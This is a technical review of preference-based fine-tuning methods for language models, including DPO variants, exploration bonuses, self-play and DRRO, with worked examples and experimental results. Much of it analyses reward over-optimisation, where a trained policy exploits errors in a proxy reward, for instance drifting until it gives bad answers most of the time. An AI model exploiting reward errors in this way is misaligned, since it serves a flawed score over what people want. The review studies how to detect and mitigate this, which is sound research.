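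The bound requires the best response to beat every alternative by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. Two wordings of the same good answer could break this condition. The bound also doesn't count the loss in quality from the weaker responses that the system generates to collect labels. It is most relevant to a developer who will use the reward model to pick from a short list of distinct candidates.

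### Reward models and direct losses

Kang shows that online DPO and reward-model training produce the same policies from the same labels if optimisation is exact and DPO searches the same set of policies that the candidate reward functions imply. Under these conditions, neither method needs fewer labels than the other.

Reward models and direct losses can differ when they search different sets. XPO's bound contains the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, while Wu and colleagues' contains the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. This suggests that a reward model does better when a simple reward explains the labels but the direct loss must search a much larger set of policies, and that a direct loss does better when its set contains a good policy but no candidate reward fits the labels. These inferences come from upper bounds, so they're only a rough guide.

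A reward model can also score responses that no judge has seen. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the language model on 512 ordered pairs of responses for each batch of 64 labels, with most pairs scored only by the reward model. They also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, which worked somewhat better than training with a fixed dataset but was not competitive with their main method. This supports using reward models for online training, though the comparison covers only the direct methods they tried.

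### When the preference model is wrong

All the guarantees so far assume that the learner's candidate models of how labels are generated include the true one. Otherwise, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. For example, if a wrong model leaves the policy at least 0.05 short of the best policy in every round, however many labels it collects, total regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 500.

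*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces *variance-reduced preference optimisation*, which adds a second, more flexible preference model to the usual one and uses it to make the training loss less noisy. According to the paper's analysis, this reduces both the variance of the fitted parameters and the policy's regret when the usual reward or preference model is wrong.

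More labels can reduce an estimate's variance without reducing its bias. Suppose an estimate is off by 0.3 on average and has a variance of 0.16, which gives a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Doubling the number of labels would typically halve the variance and cut the error to 0.17, but the 0.09 from bias would remain even with unlimited labels.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, aim to remove the bias as well. Their estimates converge to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. This could appeal to a developer who suspects that judges do not follow reward but has no good evidence that they follow regret. Knowing which policy generated the responses would give some protection if the developer's model of the judges is wrong.

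### Labels saved in experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with another model as the judge. The trained model scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a length-controlled chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 when trained the same way without the exploration term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 with the term and 24.9 without it. They warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so these gains could be noise.

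Asghari and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label per prompt. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 extra output networks predicted which response would win each possible pairing, and the judge labelled the pair for which the networks' predictions differed most. For one question about the sentiment of a sentence, the system selected a pair with the answers "positive" and "neutral" rather than a pair in which both answers were "positive".

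With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that training on fixed data reached with 200,000. The comparison uses full learning curves, so it measures the saving in labels directly. The tenfold saving reflects more than exploration, because the method also samples from an improving model and adds a small positive number to each training signal to prevent a collapse in quality. The figure of a 1,000-fold saving is a projection that extends the fixed-data curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 actually used.

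A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the preference labels in these experiments and was also used to calculate the final win rates. The saving is therefore real by that model's standard, but people might judge the trained model's answers differently. The simulated labels also followed the Bradley–Terry model of reward exactly, which human labels may not do.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and Zhang (2026) calculate the exploration bonus from past preference data and report better sample efficiency than strong baselines. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines random exploration with a statistical design for choosing informative queries, and updates infrequently to reduce annotators' work.

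### Self-play when preferences form a cycle

Sometimes no reward function can explain the labels. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A score for each answer would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Regret doesn't help, because it also gives each answer to a prompt a single score.

Researchers then treat preference as a game between two policies, which a policy wins when the judge prefers its response. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) looks for the von Neumann winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. In the example, this policy answers A one-sixth of the time, B one-sixth and C two-thirds, and it wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Always answering A would give the highest average win rate against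 the other two answers, but it would lose 60% of the time to a policy that always answers C.

No-regret learning offers a way to find such a policy. Here regret compares the learner's total win rate with that of the best single response in hindsight, and "no-regret" means that the average shortfall tends to zero. In self-play, the learner's opponent in each round is a copy of its current policy, π_t, so its expected win rate is always one-half. For any fixed response y, therefore,

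average over rounds of P(y preferred to π_t) ≤ 1/2 + Regret(T)/T

The left side is also y's win rate against a policy that picks one of the T rounds at random and answers as the model did in that round. If the average regret is 0.02, no response can beat this mixture more than 52% of the time. The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the latest policy, which may keep cycling between A, B and C.

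*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) applies no-regret learning to language models in this way. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound also covers games with a KL penalty, again with the factor e^(1/β). *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds deliberate exploration and proves a regret bound. Its method does not train a full preference model in every round.

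### Online regret does not depend on regret-based labels

None of these guarantees requires judges to respond to regret. XPO's bound assumes that they respond to reward, Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner observes the reward itself, and the self-play results don't require a score.

A regret-based account of the labels does not ensure low online regret either. In the two-answer example, regret as Knox and colleagues define it predicts the same labels as reward, so a learner that switched to this account would still need about 500,000 pairs before the good answer appeared. RePO's version has no mechanism for finding new answers either.

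A developer could use an exploration method to choose the pairs and a regret-based loss to learn from them. When labels can be collected during training, though, there is better evidence that exploration reduces the number needed than that a regret-based loss does.

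## Checking whether a direct preference loss over-optimises

Past a certain point, further training on preference labels can make a model worse. The standard check is to measure the model's true quality at several distances from the reference policy. If the model over-optimises, quality rises with distance, peaks and then falls.

For models trained with reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold reward follows a simple curve:

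R(d) = d(a − c log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The constants a and c depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. Setting the slope of R to zero gives a − c log d − c = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/c − 1), where R = c × d. With a = 1 and c = 0.4, R peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, which is a KL of 20. At a KL of 100, R has fallen to 0.8, and at about 148 the model is no better than the reference policy.

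The peak is sensitive to the constants. Lowering c from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from a KL of 20 to 106, so a KL that was safe for one model and dataset may not be safe for another. A developer has to trace the curve again for each new model or dataset, usually by training with several values of β and saving checkpoints during training.

### The curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues ran this check on three direct preference losses. Each is a function of the margin m, which is β times the gap between the two responses' log ratios:

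- DPO uses −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows.
- Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses (m − 1)², which penalises margins above 1 as well as below it.
- Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − m), which has no effect on a pair once its margin reaches 1.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β and evaluated the models during and after one pass through the data. They had no gold reward model, so they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

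With all three losses, performance rose and then fell. When β was small enough to allow a lot of drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the data, or 23,000 pairs, and got worse as the KL kept rising. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO drifted less than the other losses at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Although SLiC, like IPO, stops at a margin of 1, it behaved much like DPO, so IPO's advantage may come from pulling back pairs that overshoot that margin.

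The paper shows the decline only in charts. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be noise. The evidence is convincing mainly because the same hump appears across losses and model sizes, and again for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma model on a dialogue dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fits about as well as their formula, so the results support a hump but not that particular equation.

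Over-optimisation did not show up in the training metrics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had much relation to its win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

GPT-4 did not label the training pairs, so part of the decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the original judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility by using the same gold reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DPO on the same summarisation task at β = 0.01, still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

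These curves complicate comparisons of sample efficiency. Suppose DPO peaks at 23,000 pairs and a rival loss keeps improving. Testing both at 92,000 pairs would make the rival look more sample-efficient, even if the two performed equally well at 23,000. Part of the gap would come from over-optimisation, which the developer could reduce by stopping DPO earlier or raising β.

### How probability moves to unseen responses

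Suppose a prompt has one preferred response, one rejected response and many others that no judge has seen. The table shows two policies that training could reach from the same reference policy, with β = 1.

| | Reference policy | On-data policy | Off-data policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Rejected response | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| All unseen responses | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
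| KL from the reference policy | 0 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response four times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. But the off-data policy gives an unseen response 95% of the time, and those responses could be good or terrible. Standard RLHF would distinguish the two policies because it samples each policy's own responses, scores them and penalises KL divergence from the reference policy.

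The loss also leaves the policy underdetermined at full scale, because each preference pair constrains only one difference between two log ratios and there are vastly more possible responses than pairs. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the labels conflict, infinitely many policies can minimise the loss, including some that favour responses outside the data. The three-action example from Contrastive Preference Learning is one such case. When labels do not conflict, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens, however unlikely the preferred response becomes.

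To see where training moves probability, they built a small decision tree with three possible actions at each step. They trained a network on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and it tended to collect on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine where it goes. Training on one pair is an extreme case, but it shows that the problem does not depend on features specific to text.

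Small values of β make matters worse. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model trained with DPO implicitly values an unfinished text by a soft maximum over every possible next token:

V_opt(s) = β log E[ exp( Q_opt(s, a) / β ) ], with a drawn from π_ref

Suppose three next tokens are equally likely under the reference policy and each has a true value of 1, but the model wrongly values an unseen one at 3. The value of the text before them should be 1, but the soft maximum gives 1.7 at β = 10, 2.1 at β = 1 and 2.9 at β = 0.1. A single error about an unseen token inflates this value more as β shrinks.

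### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

In the off-data policy, the probability of the preferred response has dropped from 30% to 4%. Researchers often see this effect, called likelihood displacement, with DPO. The preferred response becomes less likely during training, and the probability of the rejected one falls even faster.

Some of this fall is unavoidable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Their average log ratio is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and becomes negative as the model moves away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this quantity and again found a hump. Win rates rose as the quantity fell moderately, then declined as it fell further.

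A developer should therefore estimate KL from text that the trained model writes, not from the dataset. For the off-data policy, the log ratios of the two labelled responses are −2.0 and −3.4, which average −2.7, but the true KL is 0.71.

Keeping the preferred response likely does not prevent over-optimisation either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC. The best models usually had a mid-range likelihood for preferred responses and a mid-range gap between preferred and rejected ones. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied answers and more wins in open-ended tasks.

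Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs that can be computed without a judge, both from the ten most likely next tokens at each point in a response. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over these tokens first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens shrank as more of it went to unlikely ones. Both signs take little enough compute to monitor throughout training. However, Shi and colleagues measured quality with a reward model on 433 prompts, so a developer should confirm that the turning points also match human judgement before using them to stop a run.

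### RPO and pessimism about unseen responses

Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) adds a supervised term to the DPO loss:

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ E[ log π_θ(y|x) ], with y drawn from a baseline policy

In practice the baseline responses are often the preferred responses in the dataset. In that case, with β = 1 and Kim and colleagues' value of η = 0.2, the loss is 0.33 for the on-data policy and 0.87 for the off-data policy, so the supervised term breaks the tie in favour of the on-data policy.

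The term can be derived from a principle of caution. Many reward functions may fit the labels about equally well. A pessimistic learner assumes the one under which the best policy gains least over the baseline. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy for a reward r achieves β log Z(x), and r(x, y) equals β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x). The gain is therefore

β log Z(x) − E[ r(x, y) ] = −β E[ log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from the baseline policy

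Z(x) cancels. Since π_ref is fixed, reducing this gain means making the baseline's responses more likely, as supervised fine-tuning does. XPO, the exploration method in the previous section, uses a similar term with the opposite sign. Caution matters more with a fixed dataset, because the learner gets no new labels to correct its mistakes.

If the true reward is among the candidates that fit the labels, the pessimistic estimate of a policy's gain is no higher than its true gain. A learner that picks the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate therefore can't do much worse than any policy whose gain the data determine well. This guarantee holds for RPO only if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model of reward and the data cover the responses of both the baseline and the good policy we want to match. Training must also find the exact minimum, and the order in which the worst reward and the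 policy are chosen must not change the answer. A large network trained on human labels may violate any of these conditions.

The results with RPO are mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation experiment, RPO still over-optimised at β = 0.01. Shi and colleagues found that a supervised term made little difference when it was too weak to change the likelihood of preferred responses. When the term did raise that likelihood, the model could over-optimise by raising it too far.

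Kim and colleagues' mathematics results are more favourable to RPO. When they trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on solutions written by a Qwen model, DPO lowered accuracy on MATH from 42.2 to 34.6 and on GSM8K from 82.0 to 77.6. RPO scored 42.6 and 84.2, slightly above the starting model on both. But on the Llama base model, which had much more room to improve, DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 20.0 to 44.5 and RPO only to 28.4. One would expect this pattern from a cautious loss, although a single value of η can't show the best trade-off.

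### χPO and a stricter measure of drift

χPO takes a different approach and adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL penalty. The χ² divergence grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. The advantage becomes clear when we ask how much a policy can exploit errors in an estimated reward. If z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), then

average error under π ≤ √E[z] × root-mean-square error under π_ref

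where E[z] is the average ratio over the policy's own answers. This average is the quantity that the χ² penalty controls.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in a million samples, and the estimated reward is too high by 10 for that answer and exact for every other. On data from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. A policy that gives the bad answer half the time has an average error of 5. Its KL is 6.2, well below the peak in the earlier example, but its average ratio is about 250,000. A developer watching only the KL would have no reason for concern, but a χ² penalty would penalise this policy heavily.

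The loss follows from the same steps as DPO's. With both penalties, weighted suitably, the best policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β( z + log z ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

so z + log z replaces log z inside the logistic function. With β = 1, this gives the on-data policy a loss of 0.05 and the off-data policy 0.20. It also reduces how far a preferred response has to move. For a margin of 2.2 at β = 0.1, with the rejected response unchanged, DPO would need the preferred response to become 3.6 billion times as likely. With z + log z, a factor of 20 is enough. The loss can still widen the gap by making the rejected response very unlikely, because log z has no lower limit.

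A guarantee based on this argument needs data from the reference policy, because the error bound is an average over that policy's responses. It also needs the reference policy to cover the good policy we compare with, so that the good policy's average ratio is moderate. If the data contain no good responses, the guarantee is not useful. As with RPO, labels must follow the assumed model of reward, and the candidate policies must include one close to the best.

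In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation experiment, χPO was the only earlier method tested that did not over-optimise at β = 0.01. Its results on dialogue were weaker, as the comparison below shows.

### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues trace over-optimisation to a penalty that DPO applies in the wrong place. If ρ is the gap between the two log ratios, the DPO loss near the start of training is approximately

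0.69 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term drives preference learning. The last term limits the size of the gap, and its gradient matches that of a KL penalty if the responses come from the model being trained. With a fixed dataset, it constrains only the responses sampled at the start. The on-data and off-data policies have the same ρ, so the last term penalises them equally even though their KLs differ by a factor of nearly four.

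Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] × [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

This makes the old pairs count as though they came from the current model. In the example, the weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the on-data policy but 0.004 for the off-data policy. Once both responses have become rare, the pair has almost no further effect, so the method stops the drift but doesn't reverse it.

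The weights can vary enormously. If both responses have 200 tokens and the model makes each token 5% more likely, the weight is about 300 million. Nguyen and colleagues cap it to stop a few pairs from dominating training, and got their best results with a cap of about 2.7. (Their printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, which would set a floor. The text describes a ceiling, so an implementation should take the minimum.)

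At β = 0.01, IS-DPO levelled off at a KL of about 30 and did not decline over two passes through the data. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and reached a higher win rate, so it does more than keep the model close to that policy.

The next table shows their results on a dialogue dataset, where they trained each method for one pass with β = 0.05. The scores are win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset, averaged over three training runs.

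| Method | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

IS-DPO did best with both judges. RPO and χPO scored below plain DPO, so guarding against over-optimisation may lower performance when drift is not severe. β = 0.05 may also have suited them badly, since the strength of the penalty at a given β differs between losses. The length penalty came second with the reward model as judge and last with GPT-4. An over-optimisation curve therefore depends on the gold measure as well as the loss, so the curve is worth drawing with more than one judge.

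These experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of pairs, so it is unclear how much IS-DPO would help at larger scale. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models over-optimised less, but their largest had only 6.9 billion parameters.

### What carries over to regret losses

As the derivations showed, RePO reduces to DPO for single-step responses, and Contrastive Preference Learning with a reference policy does so for complete responses of any length. In the three-response example, both would therefore give the on-data and off-data policies the same loss of 0.22. Interpreting the labels as regret does not by itself prevent over-optimisation, because it can leave the loss unchanged.

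Measuring a response against the value of the best available behaviour, V_opt, doesn't help either. V_opt is the soft maximum from earlier, so an overrated token that no judge has seen raises V_opt above its true value.

RePO has an extra look-ahead term on longer responses, so this doesn't prove that it over-optimises there. That term could help or harm, but the loss still depends on one difference per pair, so it leaves the same kind of freedom.

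The pair of three-token responses from the derivation of RePO shows this. The model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.048. If training halves the probability of every token in both, the preferred response falls to 0.025 and the rejected one to 0.006, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 75% to 97%. Every log ratio and look-ahead term falls by the same amount in both responses, so the margins don't change. The loss is still 0.34 for DPO, 0.90 for RePO and 0.21 for RePO_det. With η = 0.2 and β = 1, RPO's supervised term would raise the loss by 0.42 and so discourage the change.

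RePO_det does not include the same protection. Its look-ahead term raises the log-probability of the preferred response's later tokens, but the full loss subtracts the corresponding term for the rejected response. RPO's derivation requires the model to stay close to a baseline policy and does not call for lowering the probability of other responses. If some of the rejected responses resemble the baseline's own, RePO_det lowers the probability of text that a pessimistic learner would keep.

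The two terms also differ in how their strength changes during training. RPO's supervised term sits outside the logistic function, so its weight stays constant. RePO's look-ahead term sits inside it, so its effect is proportional to σ(−margin). At a margin of 4, σ(−margin) is 0.018, so the term has almost no effect on pairs that the model already ranks confidently. RPO's guarantee therefore does not apply to RePO, which would need its own proof.

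If KL_seq were computed exactly, the pull towards the preferred response's author would discourage the trained model from abandoning plausible continuations that are not in the data. But the loss also falls as the trained model moves away from the rejected response's author, and KL has no upper limit, so the model could keep lowering the loss in this way. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics data, the same model wrote both responses, so the loss would pull the trained model towards that author at some points in the text and away from it at others.

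Kim and colleagues report benchmark scores for RePO but no curve of gold reward against KL. Some of the scores are consistent with less over-optimisation than DPO. For example, RePO_det held up better than DPO on both MATH and GSM8K with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. But a final score cannot show whether a model has passed its peak or never learned much. Unequal settings also confound the comparison, since RePO used a higher β, which favours less drift, and a higher learning rate in the Qwen runs, which favours more.

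The data RePO requires could be useful here even if its loss does not reduce over-optimisation. The importance weights in IS-DPO and the error bound behind χPO both assume that the reference policy wrote the responses. When other models wrote them, the relevant ratio is π_θ/μ, which a developer can compute only with the probabilities from the behaviour policy, μ. RePO already requires these probabilities, so the same records would allow importance sampling on data from several models.

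## Training against worst-case regret under an uncertain reward model

Wang and colleagues propose distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), which, unlike the direct losses in the previous section, keeps a separate reward model but changes how training uses its scores. DRRO treats the scores as approximate and looks for a policy that would fall only slightly short of the best one if the scores were wrong. Unlike RePO, DRRO involves no claim about how people form preferences.

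### Plausible rewards and the worst case

For a single prompt, number the possible responses 1 to n. Let r_i be the proxy reward of response i, and π_i the probability that the model gives it. DRRO counts a list of true rewards s_1 to s_n as plausible if the reward model's errors add up to no more than a budget δ:

Σ |s_i − r_i| ≤ δ

With δ = 1, the reward model may be wrong by 1 about one response, or by 0.1 about each of ten.

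Wang and colleagues start from a more general set, which contains probability distributions over rewards because users disagree about what is good. The set is limited to distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the proxy. This distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. A policy's expected value depends only on the average reward of each response, so the general set reduces to the simple one above. The approach belongs to a line of work that includes *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025).

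The worst-case regret of a policy has a closed form:

worst-case regret = δ + max( r_i − δπ_i ) − Σ π_i r_i

Suppose response i is the best. The shortfall is then largest if the reward model underrated that response by the whole budget, δ. Correcting the error raises the value of always giving response i by δ, but raises the policy's value by only δπ_i. The shortfall is therefore r_i + δ − Σ π_j r_j − δπ_i, and the formula is its maximum over all responses.

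### Two responses and three policies

Suppose two responses have proxy rewards of 1 and 0.5, and δ = 1. A policy that always gives the first response has a worst-case regret of 1 + max(0, 0.5) − 1 = 0.5, which occurs if the second response has a true reward of 1.5.

DRRO does better by randomising between the two responses. The proxy puts the first response ahead by 0.5, but with errors of up to 1, that response could really be ahead by 1.5 or behind by 0.5. If the policy gives the first response with probability p, it loses 1.5(1 − p) in the first case and 0.5p in the second. Both losses are 0.375 at p = 0.75, and any other p makes one of them larger, so DRRO chooses (0.75, 0.25). *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies the same reasoning to choosing between a treatment and no treatment. The minimax-regret policy always picks the better option when the data identify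 it, and randomises otherwise.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises worst-case value instead. Under the same set of plausible rewards, the worst error is to overrate the response that the policy gives most often, so DRO maximises

Σ π_i r_i − δ max( π_i )

This is 0 for the policy that always gives the first response, 0.125 for DRRO's choice and 0.25 for the even split (0.5, 0.5), which DRO chooses. The even split has a worst-case regret of 0.75, twice that of DRRO's choice. The next table shows how often each method gives the first response as the budget grows.

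| δ | DRRO | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 50% |

Once DRO starts to hedge, its policy no longer depends on which of the two responses the proxy ranks higher, whereas DRRO still gives the higher-ranked one more probability. With more than two responses, DRRO spreads probability first to those with proxy rewards close to the highest. A third response with a proxy reward of −1 would get no probability at δ = 1.

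Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO achieves at least as much true reward as DRO whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. In the example, if the proxy rewards are exactly right, DRRO earns 0.875 on average and DRO earns 0.75. But always giving the top response would earn 1, so neither method is needed in the case the theorem covers.

Over-optimisation involves responses that the proxy ranks too high, and in such cases DRO can instead do better than DRRO. Suppose the proxy rewards for two responses are 3 and 1, but the true rewards are 0 and 1. With δ = 1, both methods always give the first response, because the budget is too small to cover the error. With δ = 3, the budget covers the error exactly, but DRRO gives the first response 83% of the time, compared with 50% for DRO. DRRO's resulting regret of 0.83 is the smallest worst-case regret achievable with this budget, so DRRO can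 favour an overrated response even when the budget is correct.

### The bonus in GRPO

Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so DRRO needs a version that works from samples. Wang and colleagues build this version on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

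Differentiating the formula for worst-case regret shows that training should add a bonus of δ to the proxy reward of the response with the highest r_i − δπ_i. The bonus favours high-scoring responses that the model rarely gives. In the example, if the policy is (0.9, 0.1), the values of r_i − δπ_i are 0.1 and 0.4, so the second response gets the bonus. Its reward becomes 1.5, against 1 for the first, and training makes it more likely. At (0.6, 0.4), the values are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first response gets the bonus and training makes that response more likely. The two effects balance at (0.75, 0.25).

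This "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one sampled response, although the response that should receive it may not be in the sample. A "soft" version divides the bonus among the sampled responses, with larger shares for higher values of r_i − δπ_i and a temperature τ that controls how even the shares are. The budget can also grow in proportion to the model's KL divergence from the reference policy, because the proxy can become less reliable as the model drifts. The extra computation is small because the model already calculates the probabilities of its own samples.

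The printed formula for the soft bonus has a practical problem. It replaces each π_i with the response's share of the group's total probability, p_i, and for a group of G responses it works out as

bonus_k = δG e_k / Σ ( e_i / p_i ), where e_i = exp( (r_i − δp_i) / τ )

If the two responses in the example are equally likely and τ = 1, the bonuses are 0.62 and 0.38. But long responses rarely have similar probabilities. If each token of one 100-token response is 10% less likely than the other's, the whole response is about 38,000 times less likely. Dividing by its very small share makes the sum very large, and both bonuses fall below 0.0001. The soft version would then be almost the same as GRPO. The paper does not report the size of the bonus during training or mention a remedy such as averaging log-probabilities per token, so anyone implementing DRRO would need to log the bonus to check whether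 it affects training.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from a public preference dataset. Each run made 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt, each up to 128 tokens long. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, after which the two agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs.

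They compared DRRO with GRPO, with PPO, an older algorithm that also trains a network to predict rewards, and with four established defences against over-optimisation. Two of these defences combine five reward models. One averages their scores, and the other also subtracts a penalty when they disagree. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's data, and InfoRM adds a penalty based on how much information a second reward model needs to represent a response. The table shows each method's highest average gain in gold reward over the starting model, across five random seeds, with the proxy gain and KL at the same point.

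| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft with dynamic budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Soft DRRO's peak is 13% above GRPO's. The gap between DRRO and DRO is much larger, and the two peaked at a similar KL, so DRO's lower peak is not just a result of slower movement. This agrees with the theory that DRO discards useful information in the ranking. The hard version of DRRO, which follows the closed form most directly, did slightly worse than plain GRPO and PPO, so the case for DRRO as a practical method depends on the soft bonus and the dynamic budget.

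DRRO may raise the peak gold reward, but the reward can still fall afterwards. Wang and colleagues observe that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far from the starting model, though they show the decline only in charts. A developer therefore still needs a trusted score to decide when to stop training.

No run included a KL penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use one, so GRPO and PPO were tested without their usual safeguard. The dynamic budget, meanwhile, gave DRRO a signal that depended on its KL. Wang and colleagues correctly argue that a KL penalty only limits the damage a flawed reward can do and doesn't repair the reward. But a developer needs to know whether DRRO beats GRPO with a well-chosen penalty, which the experiment didn't test.

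The tuning also favoured DRRO. The researchers tried about 35 combinations of budget, temperature and bonus type, and chose settings by the gold model's scores. They describe no similar search for the baselines. Four of the baselines are defences against over-optimisation, and all four did worse than no defence. The ensembles also used five different small reward models in place of the main proxy, so their results partly reflect the quality of those models. DRRO leads GRPO by 0.16 and the table has no standard deviations, so it is hard to say how much of that lead would remain with equal tuning.

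Two further comparisons varied the proxy. Without fine-tuning, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, and over-optimisation was more severe. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed much more alike. One would expect this pattern if DRRO helps by hedging against errors in the reward.

The gold reward was itself a learned model, and no people judged the responses. The dialogue results in the previous section showed that rankings can change with the judge, so a peak of 1.43 on one reward model's scale may not mean that users would prefer the result.

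### How a small reward error becomes a large regret

DRRO's guarantee covers only errors within the budget, so the developer has to estimate how wrong the reward model is. Wang and colleagues suggest using both the proxy and the gold reward model to score a pilot set of responses from the initial model, and taking the total difference as a first guess. This can miss errors on responses that are rare in the initial model but become common during training, which is the problem χPO's penalty targets.

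*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case of this. Suppose a good answer is worth 0 and a bad one −1, but an automated judge scores bad answers at +1. If the initial model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 responses, the judge's mean squared error on that model's responses is only 0.004, and the judge misranks 0.2% of random pairs. Training with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model gives bad answers 96% of the time. With β = 1, it would give them 0.3% of the time.

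They also prove a general bound. If the responses used to check the judge come from a distribution ρ, then

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) · C · Var( true reward − learned reward ), with the variance taken over ρ

The shortfall is measured in the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under ρ, over all policies on a path between the trained policy and the ideal one. In the example, the variance is 0.004 but C is about 960, so the bound at β = 0.1 is 19, while the actual shortfall is 1.6. The bound is loose, but the large C correctly indicates the danger.

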